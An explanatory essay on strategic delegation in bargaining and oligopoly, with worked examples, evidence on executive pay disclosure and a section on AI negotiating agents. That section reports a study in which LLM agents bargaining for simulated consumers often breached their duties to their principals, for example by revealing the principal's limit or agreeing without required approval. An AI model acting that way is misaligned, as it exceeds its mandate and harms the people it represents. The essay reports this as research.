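# Strategic delegation to AI agents: can visible preferences commit a principal?

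## Why would someone want an agent whose preferences differ from their own?

In strategic delegation, a person or firm (the principal) sends an agent to bargain or compete on its behalf, and chooses or pays the agent so that their preferences differ. The principal bears the result. The agent may be a manager, a lawyer, an insurance company or, more recently, an AI system. Economists usually treat a gap between what a principal wants and what its agent wants as a problem that good pay schemes and supervision should close. In strategic delegation the principal creates the gap on purpose, because the other side will look at the agent it faces and adjust its own behaviour.

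Most of the theory dates from before anyone could delegate a negotiation to software. Firms now do this. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*). These agents run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The old theory applies to them with some changes. It begins with the example of a man buying a house.

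### Schelling's house buyer

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) asked how two people settle on a price when a range of prices would suit them both. Each would rather concede a little more than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so no price in the range looks like a natural stopping point. Schelling answered that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

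Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher won't persuade the seller, who can see that the buyer would still come out $3,000 ahead at $17,000. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house, and a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale will take it.

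The forfeit has to be large enough. With only $1,000 at stake, the buyer would still gain from any price below $19,000, and the seller could work that out. Schelling's buyer has made a commitment, which means he has bound himself to later conduct that he would otherwise want to abandon. He wins because he can't abandon his limit, even though he would like to once the seller asks for $17,000.

Hardly anyone can find a partner for a bet like that, and Schelling admitted that the example was artificial. Using an agent is a more ordinary way to get the same effect. If the buyer acts for a board of directors that has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, he is as constrained as the man with the bet and has the same bargaining advantage. The agent binds the principal through instructions that nobody can change in time.

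An agent can also bind the principal by having stakes of its own. After a car accident, a private driver who threatens to sue is not very convincing, since a lawsuit would probably be more trouble than it is worth. The driver's insurance company is more convincing because it will face many more accident claims and has a reputation to protect in all of them. The driver benefits because the insurer's preferences really do differ from the driver's own.

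Schelling (1980) went further in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He wrote that a rational player may have good reason to choose irrational partners or agents, and gave the example of extortionists who employ sadists to collect for them. He also used a small game to show that the agent need not be a sadist. Two players move in turn, and if both play for themselves, the first mover gets 5 and the second gets 1. The second mover would much prefer another outcome, worth 5 to him and 3 to his opponent, but he can't reach it because the first mover knows how he will reply. So he irreversibly hands his reply to a third party whose own payoffs favour the same reply whatever the first mover does. The first mover then does best to switch, and the second mover gets his 5. Even if he has to pay the third party 2, he keeps 3, compared with the 1 he would have got by playing for himself.

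### A worked example: hiring someone to say no

Game theorists have since made the argument more exact, and following it requires two of their concepts. The first is Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives a simple reason to care about it. If everyone believed a prediction that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would want to deviate from it, so believing the prediction would make it fail.

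Some Nash equilibria, however, depend on threats that a player would not carry out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that does not depend on such threats. In a game where people move in turn, we can find one by starting at the last decision, asking what the person making it would do, and working backwards.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, show the difference with a small bargaining game. A proposer makes a low or high offer, which a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts a low offer, the proposer gets $5 and the responder gets $1. If she accepts a high offer, the payoffs are reversed. If she refuses, both get nothing.

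Suppose the responder plans to refuse a low offer and accept a high one. The proposer's best reply is to offer high, since $1 beats nothing, and the responder has no reason to change a plan that brings her $5. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on a threat she would not carry out. If the proposer offers low, she must choose between $1 and nothing, and she will take the dollar. He knows this, so he offers low. The only subgame-perfect outcome is a low offer that the responder accepts, which gives him $5 and her $1.

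Now suppose the responder hires an agent to answer for her, and the proposer reads the agent's contract before he makes his offer. In this literature, a contract is whatever fixes the agent's preferences, which for a human agent is normally a pay scheme. Koçkesen and Ok consider two contracts. Under the "tough" contract, the agent earns a fee only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. Under the "weak" contract, the agent earns the fee for accepting any offer.

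| What happens | Proposer gets | Responder gets, before hiring costs | Agent gets, tough contract | Agent gets, weak contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low offer, agent accepts | $5 | $1 | nothing | fee |
| Low offer, agent refuses | $0 | $0 | fee | nothing |
| High offer, agent accepts | $1 | $5 | fee | fee |
| High offer, agent refuses | $0 | $0 | nothing | nothing |

We can work backwards again. An agent on the tough contract earns the fee by refusing a low offer and nothing by accepting it, so the agent refuses. The agent accepts a high offer. The proposer has read the contract, so he knows that a low offer will bring him nothing and a high offer will bring him $1. He therefore offers high.

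Because the agent gains from refusing a low offer, it can credibly threaten to do so, which the responder could not do herself. The proposer therefore makes a high offer and the agent accepts it, so the agent never has to carry out the threat.

The responder pays the agent's fee and, in the model, a separate cost of arranging the contract. If the fee is $1 and the arranging costs 50 cents, she keeps $3.50, compared with the $1 she would have made alone. Hiring the agent is worthwhile as long as the fee and cost total less than $4, the difference between a high offer and a low one. The proposer has no use for an agent in this game because he already gets $5 by playing for himself, the most any outcome would give him.

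I think the weak contract better shows why someone would want an agent with different preferences. An agent on that contract accepts any offer, just as the responder would in person, so the proposer makes a low offer and the responder ends up with $1 minus the cost of hiring. Hiring an agent who shares her preferences only costs her money here, because all the value of delegating comes from the difference in preferences.

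A tough agent, such as the one on the tough contract, presses its side's claim harder than the principal's true interests would lead it to, and a soft agent presses it less hard. Toughness creates no new wealth in this game. The two sides share $6 whichever offer the agent or the responder accepts, and the tough contract moves $4 of it from the other side to the principal, less the cost of hiring the agent.

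### What the example takes for granted

The responder's success depends on three assumptions in the model: the proposer sees the contract before he acts, nobody can change it afterwards, and the agent follows it. If any of these fails, the proposer may make a low offer again.

The proposer raised his offer because he had read the contract. If he had known only that he faced an agent, he would have had to guess what the agent's pay depended on, and Michael Katz showed in 1991 that hidden contracts lose most of their power to commit. The other side must also learn of a commitment in time to respond to it. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by post, each bound by a final offer from the moment of signing it. If their letters cross, they are bound to incompatible prices and there is no sale.

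Keeping the contract unchanged is harder. Suppose the proposer reads the tough contract but offers low anyway. If the agent refuses, the responder gets no money and still has to pay for hiring the agent. She could instead promise to pay the agent's fee if it accepts. The agent loses nothing and she gains a dollar, so neither has a reason to object. A proposer who expects this renegotiation will offer low from the start.

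Koçkesen and Ok assume that the principal and agent can't secretly change the contract after showing it. Economists call such a change renegotiation, though "secret revision" is more descriptive. Schelling had noticed the same weakness in his house buyer's bet. The seller could go to the third party, threaten to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing, and offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer. Schelling suggested betting with a number of people, so that rounding them all up would cost too much.

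The last assumption, that the agent does what the contract rewards, seems harmless in a model where the agent cares only about the fee, but real agents have other motives. Schelling remarked in a footnote that some bargaining agents are rewarded more for reaching an agreement than for its terms. Their incentives are close to those of the weak contract, whatever their instructions, so an opponent who knows how they are rewarded will not take their toughness very seriously.

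### What an AI agent has instead of a contract

An AI agent draws no salary, so nobody can make it tough by paying it for refusals. Its conduct depends on its model, instructions, tools, settings, and the limits on what it may do. Well before language models, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) described an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits the player who sends it, which is almost literally true of a software agent.

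The instructions are the part that most resembles a contract. They usually take the form of a prompt, a text the model receives before it starts work, which Liang and Xu treat as the agent's mandate. Their example is patience. In bargaining theory, the side that minds delay less tends to get the better deal. A firm has some real cost of waiting, but it can tell its agent to bargain as though that cost were lower or higher. A firm in a hurry can therefore send a patient agent, a form of strategic delegation that takes one line of text.

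Other parts of the configuration come from the company that trained the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking of instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. Under this ranking, the model should follow the higher authority when instructions conflict. In presenting its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic names a few "hard constraints", things Claude should never do. A principal who uses such a model also takes on these limits.

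Finally, a principal may want an agent that is unable to do certain things. A purchasing agent whose payment software cannot release more than $16,000 would be in much the same position as the buyer with the absent board. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a similar restriction, but one meant to support cooperation. Its "moral AI" cannot take advantage of a partner who cooperates, so someone who sees that a counterpart uses it can rely on cooperation without knowing the counterpart's character. Visible restrictions can therefore commit a principal to cooperating as well as to holding firm.

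The parts of an agent's configuration seem to differ in how well they meet the conditions assumed in the ultimatum game. A principal can most easily add toughness through the prompt, but the prompt is also the easiest part to rewrite a minute after showing it to the other side. The limits that a developer trains into a model are much harder for the principal to alter, which helps with commitment, but the principal did not choose them. The other side may well be using the same model, in which case those limits give neither party an edge.

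AI agents also do not reliably follow their mandates. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the difficulty of specifying rewards for AI to economists' long-standing difficulty in writing complete contracts, and concludes that one cannot be sure what a trained agent is optimising. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models bargain for simulated consumers over things like refunds and deposits. Across all models, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty to the principal. The breaches Liu tracked included telling the other side the principal's limit and agreeing without a required approval. An opponent who knows of such failure rates will discount a tough prompt even after reading it in full.

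AI agents have an advantage over lawyers and managers because a principal could, in theory, let the other side, or someone both sides trust, examine an agent's code and instructions to predict how it will respond to a low offer. For this reason, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents might serve as credible commitment devices, meaning that others believe the commitment will hold. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that the other side may not be able to inspect all of the code, and that the owner may modify it after the inspection. Whether a visible AI agent can commit its principal therefore depends on whether inspection can reveal the configuration that will be running when the offer arrives, and whether the agent will then behave as that configuration suggests.

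## When should competing firms choose tougher agents, and when softer ones?

In the bargaining examples, the other side could only give way to a tough agent or lose the deal. When firms compete for customers, a company facing a rival's aggressive manager can either cut back and leave the rival more of the market, or fight for its share. An owner who wants to gain from hiring an aggressive manager has to know how the other company will respond.

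Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987), and Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987) analyze this choice for markets with a few large firms. In the first stage of their models, the design game, each owner chooses a pay scheme for its manager. In the second, the managers see both schemes and compete. Owners care only about profit, and managers care only about their pay.

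### Paying a manager to overlook some of the costs

In these models, the manager's pay depends on a weighted sum of profit and revenue. Put a weight of w on profit and 1 − w on revenue. Since profit is revenue minus cost, the sum comes to:

revenue − w × cost

The manager therefore behaves like an owner whose costs are w times the real ones. If a unit costs $40 to make and w is 0.7, the manager acts as if it cost $28 and wants to sell more than the owner would. If w is above 1, revenue counts against the manager, who acts as if units cost more than they do and wants to sell less. A firm with an AI agent could skip the pay formula and put the false cost in the agent's instructions.

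### When firms choose quantities

Suppose two firms, A and B, make the same product at a cost of $40 a unit. Their managers choose outputs at the same time, and the price in dollars is 100 minus total output. Economists call this Cournot competition.

Write m_A for the unit cost that A's manager acts on, and q_A for A's output. The manager chooses q_A to maximise (100 − q_A − q_B − m_A) × q_A, and the best choice is:

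q_A = (100 − m_A − q_B) / 2

So A's manager makes half a unit less for every extra unit expected from B. B's manager reasons in the same way, and solving the two equations together gives:

q_A = (100 − 2m_A + m_B) / 3

If both managers act on the true cost of $40, each firm makes 20 units. The price is $60, so each firm earns $20 a unit, or $400 in total.

Now suppose A's owner visibly hires a manager who acts as if the cost were $28. A's output rises to 28 units. B's manager anticipates this and cuts output to 16. The price falls to $56, which leaves a true margin of $16 per unit. A earns $448 and B earns $256.

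Hiring a manager who overproduces raises A's profit only because B's manager responds by producing less. If B had kept making 20 units, the price would have fallen to $52 and A would have earned $336, less than it did originally.

B's owner can hire the same kind of manager. Each cell below gives A's profit and then B's.

| | B's manager acts on $40 | B's manager acts on $28 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's manager acts on $40** | $400, $400 | $256, $448 |
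| **A's manager acts on $28** | $448, $256 | $288, $288 |

A earns more with a tough manager whichever manager B has. If B's manager is not tough, A earns $448 instead of $400, and if B's manager is tough, A earns $288 instead of $256. The same is true for B. Both owners therefore hire tough managers and earn $288 each, although they would have earned $400 each if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had both chosen differently.

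The figure of $28 comes from the owners' own calculation. With the outputs above, A's true profit is:

(m_A + m_B − 20) × (100 − 2m_A + m_B) / 9

A's owner earns the most by setting m_A = (140 − m_B) / 4. If B's manager acts on the true cost of $40, A's best figure is $25, which earns A $450, slightly more than the $448 in the table. But $25 is not an equilibrium, because B's owner would then want to move its own manager away from $40. Each owner's choice is the best reply to the other's only when both choose $28, since (140 − 28) / 4 = 28. The pay scheme that produces this figure puts 70% of the weight on profit and 30% on revenue.

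### When firms choose prices

Now suppose the firms sell similar but not identical products, such as two brands of coffee, and the managers choose prices. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Each unit costs $10 to make. Firm A sells 100 − 2p_A + p_B units, where p_A and p_B are the two prices, so it loses two sales for every dollar it adds to its own price and gains one for every dollar B adds. The same holds for B.

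A's manager maximises (p_A − m_A) × (100 − 2p_A + p_B), and the best price is:

p_A = (100 + 2m_A + p_B) / 4

Each manager now raises the price by 25 cents for every dollar the other adds. If both act on the true cost, each charges $40, sells 60 units and earns $1,800.

In this market, a tough manager reduces the owner's profit. If A's manager acts as if the cost were $6, A's price drops to about $37.87. B's manager responds by cutting B's price to about $39.47, and A's profit falls to $1,776.

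A does better with a soft manager. If A's manager acts as if the cost were about $14.10, A's price rises to $42.18, B's manager raises B's price to $40.55 in response, and A earns $1,808. The gain is small and again depends on the rival's response. If B had stayed at $40, A would have earned only about $1,790.

| | B's manager acts on $10 | B's manager acts on $14.10 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's manager acts on $10** | $1,800, $1,800 | $1,866, $1,808 |
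| **A's manager acts on $14.10** | $1,808, $1,866 | $1,874, $1,874 |

Each owner again has a best choice whatever the other does, but this time that choice is a soft manager, and both owners gain when both choose one. Each firm then charges about $42.73, sells about 57 units and earns about $1,874. A soft manager also benefits the rival more than the firm that chooses it. If only A's manager is soft, A gains $8 and B gains $66.

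As before, A's owner does best by setting m_A = (1,550 + 2m_B) / 112, and in equilibrium both owners choose 1,550 / 110, or about $14.09. The corresponding pay scheme puts a weight of about 1.4 on profit and about minus 0.4 on revenue, so selling more lowers the manager's pay unless the extra sales bring in enough profit.

### Does the rival retreat or follow?

In both markets, owners distort their managers' incentives so that the rival responds in a way that helps the owner's firm. A tough manager at A leads B to make less in the quantity example, while in the price example it takes a soft manager to get B to charge more.

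Economists call the two situations strategic substitutes and strategic complements, the terms used by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer in *Multimarket Oligopoly*. Actions are strategic substitutes if more aggression by one firm makes its rival less aggressive, as when A's extra output makes B cut back. They are strategic complements if it makes the rival more aggressive, as when A's price cut makes B cut its price too. Owners should choose tough agents when actions are substitutes and soft agents when they are complements.

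Quantity competition favors tough agents and price competition favors soft ones, but the distinction is hard to draw in practice. An owner can't tell which agent to hire just by checking whether the firm sets its own prices. Bloomfield (2018) notes in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* that many other kinds of competition can favor either tough or soft agents. Firms that post prices but first have to build factories may also in effect be competing in quantities, because each can sell only what it has the capacity to make. Tough managers are therefore more likely to help firms in mining and shipbuilding, where capacity changes slowly, than firms in industries that can expand output quickly.

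### What happens to buyers

Buyers benefit from the prisoner's dilemma in the quantity example. When both owners hire tough managers, the price falls from $60 to $52 and total sales rise from 40 units to 48. Consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they actually pay, rises from $800 to $1,152. This $352 gain exceeds the two firms' combined loss of $224.

In the price example, delegation hurts buyers more than it helps the owners. The price rises by about 7%, from $40 to $42.73, and sales fall. Consumer surplus drops by about $320, while the two firms together gain about $149.

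Sklivas described these shifts as moving towards perfect competition when firms choose quantities, and towards collusion when they choose prices. Neither shift is complete in these examples. Perfect competition would lower the price in the quantity example to the $40 cost, and coffee firms that fixed their prices together would charge $55. But the owners in the price example raise prices without talking to each other. They only have to make their managers' pay schemes visible, so a competition authority might have more reason to worry about openly soft agents than openly tough ones.

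### Do firms pay their managers this way?

The main objection to applying these models to real companies is that they assume each manager knows how the rival's manager earns a bonus, but managers' pay schemes are rarely public. Before 2006, listed US companies already had to report how much they paid top executives, but Bloomfield found that they rarely, if ever, explained in detail what the executives had to achieve to earn it. Some described their plans voluntarily, but research he cites found that firms routinely departed from those plans afterwards.

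In 2006 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring firms to disclose executive pay in detail, including the measures and targets behind it. The commission wanted to inform investors, not to influence competition between firms, so Bloomfield could use the rule to test the theory. If owners use pay as a commitment, they should add revenue targets once rivals can see and believe them, mainly where aggression makes rivals cut back. Large firms should react most, because a small firm's output hardly affects its rivals' decisions.

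He followed 866 firms from 2002 to 2009 (4,156 yearly observations) and recorded whether any of the chief executive's pay depended on a sales target. He used three measures to sort industries into substitutes and complements, since no single measure is reliable.

In the industries with strategic substitutes, about 15% of firms used revenue-based pay before the rule, whatever their market share. In 2006, 21% of firms with above-median market shares used it, compared with 14% of the rest. The increase also followed the compliance dates. Firms whose financial year ended in December had to comply in 2006, and most others had another year. Among the firms with larger shares, use of revenue-based pay rose by about 10 percentage points in 2006 for those with December year-ends. For the others, it did not change until 2007, when it rose by about 12 points. Bloomfield found no similar pattern in industries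 with strategic complements.

He also found that when a firm introduced revenue-based pay, its production costs relative to its assets were about 5% higher, as expected if the chief executive was producing more. Chief executives evidently cared about the targets, since they were about ten times as likely to just reach one as to just miss it. Firms also seem to have noticed their rivals' pay plans. In industries with strategic substitutes, a one-standard-deviation increase in rivals' disclosed use of revenue-based pay went with a 2.6% fall in a firm's own production costs. Rivals' use of such pay before the disclosure rule had no detectable effect.

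In the later journal version, *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, Bloomfield (2021) also reported that the change in pay coincided with higher production spending and lower profit margins. This is roughly what the quantity model implies when both sides hire tough managers.

Firms can have other reasons to reward revenue. Bloomfield's *Compensation Disclosures and Strategic Commitment* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) outlines the usual view of executive pay, which is that owners use it to get managers to work hard. If costs swing unpredictably, for instance, owners may prefer to judge a manager on sales, which the manager can control better. But a change in those conditions would probably have affected other parts of the pay package too, and Bloomfield found no comparable change in the use of earnings or cash-flow targets, or in the share of pay that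 depended on performance.

This is good evidence that some large firms use visible pay to make rivals retreat, but weaker evidence of how much this matters. Even in 2006, about four in five of the firms with larger market shares had no revenue target for their chief executive. The data also do not show how heavily each target weighed in the pay package, and Bloomfield treats the links with production costs as only suggestive.

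Evidence of deliberately soft managers is harder to find. In industries with strategic complements, owners should want less emphasis on revenue, but most firms had no revenue target to remove, so the absence of a change there is inconclusive. Owners can also soften a manager by letting pay rise with the rival's profit, as Aggarwal and Samwick (1996) modelled in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*. This makes the manager less eager to undercut the rival. In the coffee market above, their formula gives the rival's profit a third of the weight of the firm's own. Each firm then charges $43.75 and earns about $1,898, more than with the revenue-based scheme.

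Aggarwal and Samwick tested this against the pay of top executives at large US manufacturing firms in 1993 and 1994. In an industry of typical concentration, an executive's pay rose by about 4 cents for every $1,000 that the firm's own shareholders gained, and by about 16 cents for every $1,000 they would have gained if the firm had performed as well as its rivals. In the least concentrated industries, which Aggarwal and Samwick took to have the closest competition between products, the figures were 0.1 cents and 33 cents. This fits price competition with soft managers, but not Aggarwal and Samwick's quantity model, in which an executive's pay should not rise when rivals do well.

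The result is open to other explanations. Bloomfield objects that it comes from comparing industries at one time, with no outside change to separate cause from coincidence. A boom in one narrow industry could lift both share prices and executive pay without any plan to soften competition. The data also predate the disclosure rule by more than a decade. Rivals could look up what an executive had earned, but they would seldom have known the pay formula, which they must know for the commitment to work.

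### What happens when everyone can see the contracts

Researchers can remove the problem of hidden contracts by running the game in a laboratory. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, used a market equivalent to the quantity example above. They gave 72 students in Berlin fixed roles as owners or managers. Each owner chose between a contract that rewarded profit alone and one that added a sales bonus, equivalent to having the manager act on $28 instead of $40. Both managers saw the contracts and then chose an output of 16, 20, 24 or 28.

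The owners mostly turned down the tough contract, although in theory they should always have chosen it. They chose it in 18% of cases when the same firms met throughout, 16% when each firm met a new rival every "year" of four rounds, and 27% when each firm met a new rival every round.

The owners had good reason to refuse the sales bonus, because a manager on the ordinary contract who faced a rival with a bonus should have cut output to 16 units but typically made much more. In the version with fixed rivals, total output when only one manager had a bonus averaged 47.3 units instead of the expected 44. At that output the margin would be about $12.70 per unit, so even if the manager with the bonus made the full 28 units, the owner would earn about $356, less than the $400 available when neither manager has a bonus.

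Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, ran a similar test with 180 participants that covered both kinds of market. Principals chose a setting that determined how much weight their agents put on each side's earnings. At a setting of 1, the agent shared the principal's interests. A higher setting made the agent want the other principal to earn less, and a lower one made the agent care about the other principal's earnings as well.

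With strategic substitutes, principals should have chosen 1.4, and chose 1.38 on average. The agents also behaved roughly as expected, unlike the managers in Berlin. The two experiments suggest that people will choose tough agents if the opposing agents give way, and that they soon notice if those agents don't.

With strategic complements, principals should have chosen soft agents, at a setting of 0.6. They chose 1.19 on average, slightly on the tough side, and this average did not fall as they gained experience. Potters and Yang attribute this to agents cooperating more than their incentives warranted. A principal whose agent and opponent were already inclined to cooperate had little to gain from making the agent softer, and could profit from making it a little tougher.

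## What does a tough agent win in bargaining, and what happens when both sides send one?

In the earlier bargaining game, the proposer made one offer, and a refusal ended the game. Most negotiators can make counteroffers, so a tough agent can also hold out longer than its principal would, besides refusing terms its principal would accept. Either kind of toughness can win money from the other side, but the two have very different results when both sides use them.

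### Choosing how patient the agent is

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) provides the standard model of offers and counter-offers. Two sides have to divide a sum of money. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-proposal a round later. They take turns until they agree. Each side's patience, d, is the fraction of its value that a dollar keeps if it arrives one round later, so at d = 0.9 a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now. Both sides know each other's d.

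Neither side will accept less than it could get by waiting, and neither has to offer more than that. Let x be the first proposer's share, and y the share that the second side would keep if its own turn to propose came. The first proposer must leave the other side d2 × y, which is what waiting is worth to it, so x = 1 − d2 × y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d1 × x. Together these give:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

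The second side accepts this split immediately.

Suppose a supplier and a retailer are dividing $1,000, and the supplier proposes first. If both have a patience of 0.9, the supplier gets $526. Suppose each principal can also send an agent that visibly bargains as if its patience were 0.99. Each cell shows the supplier's payoff, then the retailer's.

| | Retailer's agent at 0.9 | Retailer's agent at 0.99 |
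|---|---|---|
| **Supplier's agent at 0.9** | $526, $474 | $92, $908 |
| **Supplier's agent at 0.99** | $917, $83 | $503, $497 |

If only the supplier sends a patient agent, its share rises to about 92%. If both do, it drops back to about 50%.

A more patient agent wins a larger share whatever the other side chooses. Raising d1 shrinks the denominator of the formula and leaves the numerator unchanged, so x goes up. The second side's share, d2 × (1 − d1) / (1 − d1 × d2), likewise goes up with d2. Neither side has a natural place to stop, because the split between two patient agents depends roughly on the ratio of their impatience. An agent at 0.999 takes about 91% from one at 0.99, close to what an agent at 0.99 takes from one at 0.9. Both principals therefore set their agents' patience as close to 1 as they can and split the money about evenly, as they would have at the start.

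An even smaller difference between the agents can decide the outcome in another version of the model, where each round costs each side a fixed amount. Rubinstein proved that the first proposer takes everything if its cost is lower. An agent that proposes first and acts as if a round costs $1.00 would take the whole sum from one that acts as if it costs $1.01.

The owners who hired tough managers in the quantity example ended up poorer. Here the principals lose almost nothing, because two patient agents still agree in the first round. This also means that exaggerating an agent's patience is free, since the agent never has to wait. The exception is when both sides actually reach 1. The formula then becomes 0/0, and neither agent has any reason to settle today instead of next year. (Whether language models bargain as patiently as their prompts tell them to is a separate question.)

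### Choosing the worst terms the agent may accept

A principal can also give its agent a reservation price, or limit, which is the worst price the agent may accept. Suppose a machine is worth $60 to its owner and $100 to a buyer. Both send agents with visible limits, and the agents settle on the price halfway between them if the buyer's limit is above the owner's. With honest limits of $60 and $100, the price is $80 and each side gains $20.

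If the seller's agent may not go below $84, the halfway point rises to $92. The seller gains $32 and the buyer $8. A buyer whose agent may not go above $76 can get the same advantage over an honest seller. But if both principals set these tough limits, there is no sale, because the lowest price the seller's agent can accept is above the highest price the buyer's agent can pay.

| | Buyer's limit is $100 | Buyer's limit is $76 |
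|---|---|---|
| **Seller's limit is $60** | $20, $20 | $8, $32 |
| **Seller's limit is $84** | $32, $8 | $0, $0 |

The managers' game is a prisoner's dilemma, but this one is a game of "chicken", because the best answer to a tough agent is an honest one, which gains $8 instead of nothing. A principal who can show a tough limit first will win. If the principals choose at the same time, in one equilibrium each picks the tough limit 60% of the time. They then lose the sale 36% of the time, and each expects to gain $12.80, compared with $20 if both agents were honest.

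Letting the principals pick any limit doesn't help. The seller's best reply to a buyer's limit of $76 is a limit of exactly $76, and the same holds for every other price between $60 and $100. Any pair of matching limits in that range is therefore a Nash equilibrium, whether at $61 or $99, and principals who expect different equilibria may fail to reach a deal. A seller's limit of $100 and a buyer's limit of $60 also form an equilibrium, with no deal, since neither side could gain by changing its limit alone.

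I think the main difference between the two kinds of toughness is that patient agents still want a deal and can always find one, whereas agents whose limits don't overlap have no deal they can both accept, even if their principals want one.

Toughness in practice is probably somewhere in between. The economist Rasmusen treats it as a matter of degree, where a tougher side gets a bigger share but more toughness on either side makes a breakdown more likely. In a simple case, each side's share is proportional to its toughness, and the chance of a breakdown is the sum of the two toughness levels. Each side then chooses a level of 0.25. They split the money evenly when they agree, but half of all negotiations fail, so each side expects a quarter of the money. The shares stay equal because a side with more than half would have more to lose from a breakdown, and so less reason to be tough.

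### When backing down has a price

The limits on these agents are absolute, but many commitments, like the house buyer's bet, only penalize backing down. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, studies a game in which two sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than is available, each side either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves and incurs a penalty for the amount it concedes. If both stick, they get nothing.

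When both sides know the penalties from the start, they always reach a deal, and the penalties affect only how much each side gets. If each side pays $1 for every dollar it concedes, the first side's share can be anything from a third to two-thirds. If the first side's penalty rises to $3 and the other's stays at $1, the range becomes 60% to 80%. If both penalties are $10, it narrows to about 48% to 52%. As with patience, a side gains only if it is harder to move than its opponent.

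The outcome is worse when the sides don't know the penalties. Vincent Crawford analysed this case in 1982, and Dutta restates his argument more simply. After making its demand, each side learns privately whether its penalty for backing down is zero or more than the whole sum at stake. Suppose each side has a 40% chance of the high penalty. In one equilibrium, each side demands 70% of the money, sticks to the demand if its penalty is high and concedes if its penalty is zero. Both penalties are high 16% of the time, and then there is no deal. On average each side gets 42% of the money, compared with 50% if they had split it equally.

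But the two sides can't rely on each other to ask for half. If one side expects a modest demand from the other and asks for more, there is a 24% chance that it will be unable to back down while its opponent can, and only a 16% chance that neither can. Dutta shows that whenever the high cost has a probability below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. Even at higher probabilities, an equilibrium with disagreement exists. At 90%, both sides can demand 95% of the money even though they then fail to reach a deal 81% of the time, because each is offered only 5% and so has little to lose.

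Dutta finds that disagreement is possible even when both sides can see both costs before deciding whether to concede, if each cost must be either zero or prohibitive. But it disappears if both sides face the same cost, the cost can also take values in between, and each side observes it with a very small error (provided they don't choose their demands at random). A greedy demand then leaves the opponent so little to gain by conceding that the opponent becomes less likely to concede, so each side prefers to demand slightly less than the other.

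### Commitments that usually work

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker conclusion in 2008. In their model, as Dutta describes it, each side can try to commit itself to a demand, and the attempt has the same probability of success however large the demand is. Both sides know this probability beforehand and then see whose attempt succeeded.

Suppose two sides are dividing $100, and each attempt to commit succeeds half the time. If only one side commits, it takes everything. If neither does, they split the money evenly, and if both do, they get nothing. The table shows what each side gets on average, ignoring the small cost of attempting to commit.

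| | B doesn't try | B tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't try** | $50, $50 | $25, $75 |
| **A tries to commit** | $75, $25 | $37.50, $37.50 |

Each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other side does, so both try, and a quarter of the negotiations leave both with nothing. This is another prisoner's dilemma. It differs from the game of chicken over the machine because a tough opponent's commitment might fail.

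More reliable commitments make both sides worse off. If attempts work 90% of the time, the two sides end up with nothing in 81% of cases and expect only $9.50 each, but either would expect just $5 if it alone stopped trying. Competing with an opponent who has committed becomes pointless only when attempts never fail. One side may then give way and leave the other with everything, but Ellingsen and Miettinen found that an outcome with a high risk of conflict is also possible.

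Giving an AI agent a tough mandate might well be a commitment that usually works. Liu's agents, for instance, often breached their duties to their principals but also often kept them. If the model is right, making such agents somewhat more dependable would cause more deals to fail when both sides use them.

With more than two parties, a lot depends on whether everyone has to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* examines groups whose members can each announce a minimum share, which then binds them with a given probability. It concludes that wasteful equilibria always exist under a unanimity rule, but that every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule. Majority rule presumably prevents waste because the others can leave out a member who asks for too much.

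### How hidden toughness leads to delay

In most of the models above, two sides that fail to agree can't try again. If they can keep negotiating, hidden toughness tends to cause delay rather than a lost deal. Dutta cites a 2000 paper by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, who supposed that each side might be an obstinate type that never accepts less than a certain share. An ordinary bargainer then has a reason to imitate the obstinate type. Since both types would say the same things, each side can only tell them apart by waiting to see whether the other gives in.

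Suppose two agents are dividing $100 and each insists on $60, so whichever gives in first gets $40. Both have a patience of 0.99, so waiting another round costs an agent about 40 cents, or 1% of the $40 it could have now. Waiting gains it $20 if its opponent gives in. The agent would therefore wait if the opponent's chance of giving in were above 2% per round, and concede at once if it were below. For both agents to be indifferent between waiting and conceding, each has to give in with a probability of about 2% per round. Half of these stand-offs would then last more than 17 rounds.

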